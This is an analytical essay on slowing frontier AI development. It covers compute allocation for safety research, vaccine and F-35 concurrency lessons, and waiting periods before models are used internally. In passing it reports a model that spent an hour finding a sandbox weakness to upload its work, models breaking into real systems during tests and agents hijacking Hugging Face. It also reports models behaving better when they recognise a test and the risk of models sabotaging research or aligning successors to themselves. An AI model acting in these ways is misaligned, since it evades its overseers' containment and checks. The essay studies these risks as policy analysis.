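*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued a complete account of how models work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Soares would want to protect this kind of long project. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey, a member of the team, announced that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

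One reason is that the team has pressing work. After the year's cyber incidents, Anthropic needed to know what its models had been "thinking" when they attacked real systems, and people outside the company wanted an explanation. The decline in written reasoning has also made it more urgent to read a model's internal activity directly. The team's tools for translating that activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved much harder.

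Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year before Anthropic's. The team there moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure its progress.

Eighteen months is still a long way ahead for a developer that releases a model every month or two. It will release 9 to 18 models in that time, so the team's results will mostly serve models that nobody has trained yet. But 18 months is very short by the standards of the toy model. If Soares is right, the two companies have taken people off the only work that later hiring can't speed up.

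The decision is easier to defend if AI keeps improving at its present rate. A ten-year project is of little use to a developer that expects dangerous capabilities in three years, unless AI can finish the project. The complete account may also have been the wrong long piece to work on, which the team could discover only by trying. Keeping a small group on the old question would be a sensible hedge, since each long piece in the toy model needs only a few people.

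### Who gives up the computing?

Safety research needs chips, and a developer with a fixed supply has to take them from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources. Taking chips from serving customers reduces service but lets every new capability arrive on its original date, while taking them from capability research delays later capabilities.

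Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses the top human experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. His main assumptions are these:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Computing at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers |
| Growth of total computing | Doubles every six months |
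| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% of the total over the 18 months |
| Longest delay to any capability | 12 months |

Half of all safety learning continues without any dedicated computing, for instance because a developer learns from watching its models in use. The other half depends on the share *s* of computing that goes to safety research, with diminishing returns:

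speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s/5%).

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At 5 per cent, knowledge accumulates fast enough to halve the danger roughly every eight months.

The limit on lost service allows safety research a constant 14.8 per cent of computing, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 per cent. Doing more of the research early lowers it further for the same loss of service. In the best plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing and falls to 5 per cent halfway through the rise in capability. This lowers the probability to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Early research works better because its findings protect against everything that follows, and because customers lose least at the start, when there is less computing and the models are worse.

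In the lower case, the same plan reduces the probability from 25 to 14 per cent. The two results are closer than they look. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a total *H*, where

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

A 75 per cent probability corresponds to an H of 1.39, and 51 per cent to 0.71. In the lower case, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The plan roughly halves the accumulated danger in both cases.

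Gan describes these figures as the consequences of a scenario, so they are not forecasts. He took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40 per cent, which assumes that safety research works rather well. If it works less well, early computing provides less protection. The result about timing seems more useful than the percentages because it follows from knowledge being cumulative, though it also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months.

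Halving the computing used for capability research throughout the period delays the end of that research by only 4.1 months, since progress falls by less than half and the supply of chips keeps growing. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate, and each unit of computing taken this way removes 25 per cent more danger than a unit taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will release. Gan finds that it is better to take computing from customers if they could use all those chips at once. If they could use none of them, capability research should give up computing as well.

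His answer also depends on how a developer divides its computing now. If capability research takes more than 64 per cent, it is a better source of computing for safety work than customer service is, however much computing customers can use, because each point taken from a large share causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 came from uses other than serving paying customers. This figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be lower, but it suggests that Anthropic should slow capability research before it cuts back service to customers.

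The dispute over serial research affects this choice. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs only time. If the share were nine tenths, extra chips would add very little knowledge, and capability research would be the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it freed. The long pieces of serial research that Soares describes are an extreme case of learning that needs time more than computing. A developer that finds his argument convincing would do better to accept a later capability date than to buy more chips for its safety team.

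## Checking the expected saving against vaccines and fighter aircraft

No developer has trained the same model twice to compare sequential with overlapping safety work, so the savings in the earlier schedules rest on invented numbers. Two large projects outside AI help show how realistic those savings are. Drug companies overlapped many stages of making the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 and won authorisation within a year. The US Department of Defense started buying the F-35 fighter before finishing the test flights, and completed the aircraft's development more than ten years late. Much of the evidence on both comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

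### From genetic sequence to vaccine in eleven months

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 or 12 January 2020, depending on the source. The drug company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, their first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. British regulators authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the same vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

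*Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021) puts the usual time at 5 to 10 years, while the review article *COVID-19 vaccines* puts it at 10 to 15. The longer figure includes exploratory research. Companies had finished most of that research before 2020, so the eleven months leave out a lot of work.

That earlier research probably saved the most time. Scientists had studied related viruses, so they knew which protein to target. Companies had also spent up to two decades developing *platforms*, vaccine-making methods that they can adapt to a new disease. Tests on cells and animals usually take 18 to 30 months, so Moderna's 63 days saved at least 16 months. Part of this saving came from overlap, because some companies ran animal studies during the human trials. But GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review of the US programme that backed six of the vaccines, also describes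 a company that already had more than ten animal safety studies on its platform. The company decided it didn't need a separate one for COVID-19 before going ahead.

Overlapping the trials saved some months too. Vaccine trials normally have three phases: a small one for safety, a larger one for dose and immune response, and a very large one to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. Five of the six companies had begun phase 3 by January 2021, all before completing phase 1. They still collected early safety results from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people. They mostly cut the waiting between phases. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, instead of its usual six months. Another skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

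Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, so the first Americans outside the trials received a dose on 14 December, three days after the FDA's decision. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) finds that manufacturing was generally on the critical path to both authorisation and supply. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. That was less than 1 per cent of the $2 trillion in its main relief law, passed that March, so even a modest chance of ending the crisis sooner justified the expense.

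Finally, regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The FDA also granted emergency authorisation before full approval. A full application typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, but emergency authorisation required a median of two months. This allowed the FDA to decide about four months earlier, while the trials continued.

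These savings can't be added together, because some cover the same months. Running work in parallel also helped some companies much more than others. Novavax had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only factory in 2019. It announced good trial results in June 2021, but European regulators authorised its vaccine only that December and the FDA only in July 2022. King attributes most of the delay to reported problems with manufacturing and quality. Novavax had the same kind of public funding as its rivals and a similarly compressed schedule, but it had prepared less beforehand.

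### What the vaccine trials had to wait for

To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers give some volunteers a placebo and wait until enough of them fall ill. Roughly,

months of waiting = cases needed ÷ (volunteers on placebo × share who fall ill each month).

A trial that needs 150 cases and has 15,000 volunteers on placebo takes two months if 0.5 per cent of them fall ill each month, and 20 months if the disease is a tenth as common. A company can shorten the wait by recruiting more people, but it can't control how many of them catch the disease. King lists the large number of infections among the reasons the results came so quickly, so the 2020 trials were fast partly because the pandemic was so severe.

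Neither more volunteers nor more money could have shortened the wait for side effects. In October 2020 the FDA asked companies to follow their phase 3 volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose. Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientist of Operation Warp Speed, said this was because an FDA analysis had found that 90 per cent of adverse events from vaccination occur within 42 days (Pink Sheet, *US FDA’s Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events*). Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart and Moderna's four, so a typical volunteer needed 81 to 88 days from first dose to the end of follow-up, about a quarter of the eleven months.

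The FDA kept the rule despite strong political pressure. The White House had reportedly blocked the guidance, causing a delay that Pharmaceutical Executive (2020) puts at several weeks, but the FDA published it anyway. FDAnews' *FDA Releases Tougher Vaccine EUA Guidance Despite White House Holdup* reports that the rule would almost certainly push any authorisation past the presidential election on 3 November. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, argued that confidence in the vaccines would depend partly on how long researchers had followed the volunteers. The guidance was formally a recommendation, but the FDA would also decide on each application, so a company that ignored it risked a refusal.

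### The F-35: buying before flying

When the F-35 program started in 2001, the Department of Defense planned to overlap much of the aircraft's development, testing and production. In 2006, before the main purchases began, GAO's director of acquisition told Congress that the department "should fly before they buy", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) compares purchases with the testing completed in time to inform them.

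| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought so far | Share of flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 | Less than 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | 2% |
| 2012 | 121 | 22% |
| 2014 (planned) | 179 | 54% |
| 2016 (planned) | 289 | 91% |

Tests then found cracks in the aircraft's structure, a faulty helmet display and a hook that could not reliably catch the wires on an aircraft carrier. To fix the structural faults, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had to change the production line and repair the jets it had already built. The programme office expected to spend about $900 million on such rework for the first four batches, or $15.5 million for each American jet. This added about 8 per cent to the average contract cost. The office expected the next six batches to need another $827 million.

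The repairs alone don't show that the overlap was a mistake, because an air force might gladly pay 8 per cent more to get working jets several years sooner. But the first 39 production jets arrived an average of 11 months late, and by 2012 the department had postponed full-rate production from 2012 to 2019. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the original development programme ended in March 2024, at a cost $250 billion above the first estimates. It lists extensive overlap and inadequate knowledge as the major causes of the programme's delays and rising costs. Nobody can say how late the F-35 would have been without the overlap, since it was also an unusually ambitious aircraft with a huge amount of software.

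*More on the F-35 Concurrency Horrors*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, quotes the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, who in 2012 called the approach "acquisition malpractice."

Defenders replied that the problem was temporary. By 2015 the estimated repair bill had fallen to $1.69 billion, from $2.57 billion in 2012. Drew, a journalist at FlightGlobal, quotes the programme's head as expecting to stop building jets that needed repairs by about 2017 or 2018. A spokesman added that the programme could save a lot of money by fixing problems faster. He had a good point, because

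jets to repair = jets already built + (jets built each month × months needed to find a fix).

At ten jets a month, cutting the time for a fix from 12 months to four would save 80 repairs. By the same formula, raising production before testing ends is risky because more jets would need each repair. Defense One (2022) reported that in 2022 GAO was still warning about repair costs while the department bought up to 152 jets a year.

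The department then used the same approach for a major upgrade. The Aviationist (2026), an online magazine, reports that US forces had received 158 jets with the new computers by September 2025, none of them ready for combat. Pilots could train in them, and the US fleet had more than 650 older jets. The new radar was also late, and the old one doesn't fit the new mounting. TWZ's *It's Official* reports that the Marine Corps accepted six jets with no radar, and that the first production radars were not due before April 2028.

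The Marine Corps told TWZ that officials had understood this risk and preferred it to building more jets of the old design, which would have needed years of extensive refitting. This argument is reasonable if the radar arrives soon and works. It would be stronger if the new mounting could also take the old radar, so that the jets could use it in the meantime.

### Why overlap worked better for the vaccines

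One difference is that the vaccine's design was stable. Moderna settled it in January, so test results from March still applied to the vaccine people received in December. Lockheed Martin's engineers made 876 design changes to the F-35 in October 2007 and were still making more than 200 a month in early 2012. Test results could therefore be out of date before anyone acted on them, and a jet could need repairs soon after it left the factory.

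Failure also did less damage to the vaccine program. When contamination at a factory in Maryland spoiled 75 million doses, the manufacturer threw them away. Operation Warp Speed had backed six vaccines on three platforms so that it could continue if some failed. The Pentagon couldn't discard jets that cost almost $200 million each. It had planned for three services to rely on the same aircraft, and every purchase made the program harder to stop.

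Public money made both overlaps possible, so it doesn't explain why only one went well. Vaccine companies normally work in sequence partly to limit their losses, and government money made that much less necessary. The government also paid for most of the F-35 programme's early overruns. GAO found that later contracts let Lockheed Martin earn part of its on-time bonus for jets delivered up to 60 days late. Public funding seems to help most when it pays for work that may turn out to be useless, and least when it protects a supplier from the cost of its own delays.

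The final check also differed. A vaccine company could make as many doses as it liked, but it couldn't sell them for general use until the FDA had seen the safety data. The department couldn't approve full-rate production of the F-35 until operational testing was complete, but it could keep buying jets under the label of low-rate production. By 2022 it was buying more than a hundred a year this way, so the check no longer prevented the purchases it was supposed to control.

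### How AI models differ from both

Like the F-35, AI models keep changing until late in development, so early test results can go out of date. Test software, secure computers and contracts with outside testers depend much less on the final version, so they are more like a vaccine platform. In the earlier schedule, the developer saved 25 days by building its evaluations during training, and the vaccine case supports that saving fairly well. It saved another 15 days by testing a late checkpoint. The F-35 is a reason to doubt that saving, unless the developer stops changing its training recipe before it takes the checkpoint.

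Models are far easier to repair than jets. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can install a better filter for every customer at once, while repairing each F-35 takes mechanics and parts. This makes it cheaper to overlap safety work with development, provided the developer keeps control of the weights, because it can't repair a copy that somebody has stolen or downloaded.

Easy copying also means a faulty model can reach every customer on the first day. Vaccines reached people more slowly because factories could make only so many doses, and this gave health officials time to notice rare side effects. By January 2021 they had found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. A trial would have needed about 90,000 vaccinated people to expect one. The FDA warned people with relevant allergies while most Americans were still waiting for a dose. An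 AI developer can get some of the same benefit by releasing a model to a small group first.

Early work on a model can be more dangerous than early work on a vaccine. An unused vaccine dose harms nobody, but in 2026 AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. A developer that wants to start testing sooner therefore has to secure the test environment sooner too.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which a vaccine or an airframe can't do, so a longer trial doesn't necessarily reveal more. The FDA could also base its two-month wait on a long record of when side effects appear. AI developers have no comparable record of how long a new model takes to show its worst behaviour, which makes it much harder to choose a minimum wait.

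## Deciding when to keep a delay on purpose

The FDA made vaccine companies monitor their volunteers for two months, regardless of how fast they could manufacture the vaccine. Some AI researchers and executives now want similar waits for AI models. A *waiting period* is a fixed minimum time between training a model and using it for a stated purpose, and extra staff or computing can't shorten it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on 30 November 2026, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

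Some of the danger doesn't depend on how fast the tests run, so a developer that finishes its tests in two days may still have reason to wait another 12 days.

### What a wait can do that faster tests can't

Some faults take a long time to appear. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so that it could upload its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour test of the new model would have missed this. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more problems of this kind as models work on longer tasks, keep memories and act in swarms.

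Suppose a certain kind of fault is equally likely to appear on any day of use and takes 30 days on average. The share that appears within *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/30).

A 14-day wait would reveal 37 per cent of these faults, a 60-day wait 86 per cent and a 90-day wait 95 per cent. The 30-day figure is invented, but developers could find the real one by recording how much use came before each known fault appeared. They could then choose a wait that would have revealed 90 per cent of them, much as the FDA did with side effects.

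A delay reveals faults that take time to appear only if people use the model during it. If the model sits unused for 60 days, or is only run on old tests, its developers will still know little about it at the end. Replaying past conversations with the new model partly solves this. OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation and reports that it improved estimates of how often models misbehave, revealed new kinds of misalignment before release and made it harder for models to recognise that they were being tested. OpenAI can also use it to assess a model before internal deployment. But past conversations can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

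The people who judge the results need time too. Apollo Research had three weekdays with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had been required to wait 14 days with a fixed version of the model, Apollo could have had ten weekdays, which is still only half of what the European code recommends. A 60-day wait would allow more than 40 weekdays. It would also remove much of the reason to hurry, since a developer gains little by finishing its tests on day 20 if it can't use the model until day 60. Amodei also wants time for the public, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI.

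His main reason for a waiting period is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which do the same in turn. Faster safety tests can speed up this loop because a new model can join the research sooner. A waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build a successor, there could be at most about six cycles a year, or 26 with a 14-day wait, however good AI became at the work.

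*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep the newest models out of AI research. Doing so postpones the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage that research and align the next model to itself.

### Why check before staff use the model

Delaying public release does nothing about these dangers if the company's own staff are already using the model. The break-ins of July 2026 all began in internal tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned more than a year earlier that internal use could lead to unacceptable misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could be too dangerous because they could be stolen. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and forecast them before training.

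A model in internal use may also be able to undermine the later checks. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests.

*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and warns developers not to delay public release unless they also delay development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. During such a delay, a company can keep using the model to build the next one while outsiders' knowledge falls behind. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's data to estimate that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026.

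Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research. Nobody would need to decide how long the wait should be, and outsiders could examine every model that was speeding up AI research. But a company impatient to use a model for research would have a new reason to rush its release.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Such a delay loses no sales at first, although engineers have to work without their best tool. It need not delay the release either. In the shortened schedule, the developer releases its model 22 days after the candidate is ready if the checkpoint results hold. A 14-day wait before internal use would fit within those 22 days, but a 60-day wait before any use, including by customers, would delay the release by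 38 days.

### Designing a waiting period

A workable rule has to settle many details, as annawang's proposal shows. A developer could not use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after filing its *hash* with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. It changes if the developer changes the weights, so the auditor can check that the model in use is the one that went through the delay. The delay would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as problems that are slow to appear became more important.

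#### When the clock starts

The clock could instead start with the first checkpoint of a training run, but then the wait might end before training did, and testers would have spent it on a weaker model. If it started with the final candidate, testers would have the right model, but the whole wait would come after training. Starting with any checkpoint similar enough to the final one would save time, but people would argue about what counts as similar. The hash avoids these arguments because every checkpoint has its own clock.

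Training can continue during the wait, since annawang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. Suppose X is 30 and the developer files a checkpoint every ten days. Once the first checkpoint's wait ends, the newest one staff can use is always between 30 and 40 days old. If the developer filed every five days, it would be at most 35 days old. Developers would therefore gain a little by giving auditors more checkpoints to examine, but would also have twice as many to test.

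Tying the wait to the model's hash can discourage developers from retraining a faulty model. Suppose the developer finds a fault on day 20 of a 30-day wait and trains it away in three days. The repaired model has a new hash, so its own 30-day wait ends on day 53. A filter outside the model would leave the hash unchanged, and the original wait would still end on day 30. A developer in a hurry might therefore cover up a fault with a filter even when it should retrain the model. An auditor could allow a shorter wait after small repairs, but would then have to decide which repairs were small.

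#### What the wait blocks

A stricter rule could stop the developer from training the next checkpoint until the wait for the last one was over. annawang rejects this for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, because each one would hold up training. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the wait, and applying them all at once in the next run could produce a larger jump in ability.

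#### Which models have to wait

Small updates to harmless models shouldn't have to wait, so a rule needs a threshold. annawang's version covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It exempts models below a minimum level of ability, and a developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt faces a penalty.

Whether an update has to wait can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose "substantially" means five points on a capability index, and a developer improves its model by two points at a time. If the auditor compared each update only with the one before, no update would ever have to wait. If the auditor instead compared each update with the last model that waited, the third would have to wait because it is six points ahead.

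#### Exceptions and conditions

In an emergency, annawang would let the auditor authorise early use of a named checkpoint, for example when a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another model that could counter it. The permission would cover only that checkpoint and that incident, and a standards or legislative body would then have to confirm or revoke it.

A wait could also end when the developer meets a condition, as Anthropic's pause on general releases will when its misuse classifiers improve. A condition is closer to what people care about than a date, which is easy to check, but reaching it tests nothing about the model. However, somebody has to judge whether the developer has met the condition. It makes sense to require both, because a developer that finds a serious fault on the last day should keep waiting.

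### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90

Amodei's proposed law and Anthropic's own trial both block less than annawang's rule would.

| | annawang's proposal | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it | 14 days, which Anthropic may extend |
| **Start** | When the developer files a checkpoint's hash | After training | After training |
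| **What it blocks** | All internal use except safety testing | Using the model to improve future frontier models | Research meant to make future models more capable |
| **Models covered** | Those substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Each model that advances the frontier |

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This exception is sensible because safety teams also benefit from the best tools, but its boundary will be hard to draw. An engineer who uses the model to fix a bug in the training software may make training both safer and more efficient. Lifland and colleagues note that auditors would have to recognise when somebody is using AI to automate AI research. The evaluators METR has placed inside Anthropic could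 start learning to do that now.

Anthropic's wording also has a gap. The promise, quoted in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers the first 14 days "after training", but it doesn't settle whether researchers may use a checkpoint while training continues. In annawang's version, researchers may not use a checkpoint until it has completed its own wait.

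Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other rivals will do the same. The Straits Times attributes the trial's short length to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with one another. A developer that waits alone gives up part of its lead, which is a good argument for a law that covers every developer. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The trial should at least show Anthropic how to enforce such a rule before a longer delay becomes compulsory.

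#### The six-week delay to pretraining

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models found many of them.

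Amodei called six weeks substantial partly because of China. Ortutay reports his view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had to finish hardening its systems, and it might have started on time if it had done that work in the summer. The 14-day waiting period is different because it would apply even if every system were secure.

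### How much a waiting period slows AI progress

Häggström estimates that six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude and, to be generous, that no progress happens during the waits.

In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model, so each wait would cost less than its full length:

days lost per wait = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one).

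Suppose each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the one before. A 14-day wait then sets research back by 14 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 2.8 days, and a 60-day wait sets it back by 12. Every new model has to wait, so over ten models the losses add up to 28 days for the shorter wait and 120 for the longer one. If a later model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set research back by 30 days. The same wait therefore slows progress more as AI does more of the research.

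Detailed simulations give results of a similar size. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of *takeoff*, the period when AI research speeds up because AI does more and more of it. They estimated the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Lifland reports the project's own median estimates for two earlier milestones.

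| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delay is longer for the later milestones, probably because more models have been delayed by then and each is a bigger improvement on the last.

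Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait rest on assumptions that favor the policy. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's law would cover only significantly more capable models and Congress is unlikely to pass it within weeks. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout takeoff, but Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments. The medians also come from wide ranges of outcomes. Gould and Bostock's results are consistent with Lifland's, but they come from the same project's model, so they can't confirm that the model is right. If new AI models speed up research less than the project's model assumes, waiting will also slow research less.

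The project estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two to three days, less than the effect of a 14-day wait. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is postponed, and the run can use those improvements when it starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps researchers from using their best tool, and it recurs with every new model, while the postponement happens only once.

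Gould and Bostock point out that none of these delays is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. In their results, a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait produces 2.1. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

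Limits on computing could have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent of computing from January 2027 would delay the fastest period of AI progress by a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more lasting, structural benefits.

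### Whether parallel safety work is enough

Amodei used to hope that investing in safety would be enough, but in September he wrote that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He changed his mind because AI was suddenly advancing much faster by helping to build itself, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

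Amodei still opposes a pause. He considers it neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He also thinks developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small.

In Gan's economic model, parallel work did about as well as a short slowdown. Moving computing from customers to safety research early on still left a 51 per cent probability of catastrophe in the main scenario, within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cut capability research. But Gan didn't let any capability arrive more than 12 months late, so his result can't rule out that a much longer slowdown would help.

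Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer delay. They don't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and they think many years of slowdown are necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

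This largely repeats the earlier dispute about serial research. If some of the remaining safety problems need decades of consecutive work, neither a 90-day wait nor a one-year cap will be enough unless AI can speed up that work. If none do, a year might be plenty.

#### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026, for the research organisation Forethought) answers the usual objection to any slowdown, that China would catch up, by arguing that the main American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads by about nine to one, rather than in a few months of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, but does research only about 1.9 times as fast because research is only partly parallel. The American company could therefore match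 its rival's pace with about 29 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The argument depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China, and it would be weaker if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not.

A waiting period limits which models researchers can use rather than how many chips they have, so the lead in models matters as well. If American models are six to 12 months ahead, a model that has waited 90 days is still three to nine months ahead of China's best. A nine-month wait could use up the whole lead. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

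Parrack adds that a steadier pace might cause no overall delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If each new model makes research 25 per cent faster, as assumed earlier, a 14-day wait delays research by 2.8 days per model. Preventing one six-week setback in every 15 models would make up for that lost time.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

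Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for example by making business harder for smaller competitors. He has an obvious commercial interest in rules that make his rivals wait whenever Anthropic does. Large companies could also afford mandatory audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones.

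But the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. The waiting period would be a strange way to protect Anthropic, because it would most hinder the companies whose newest models speed up research the most. The charge that the law protects Anthropic would be more convincing if the final version extended the same audits and waits to companies far behind the frontier.
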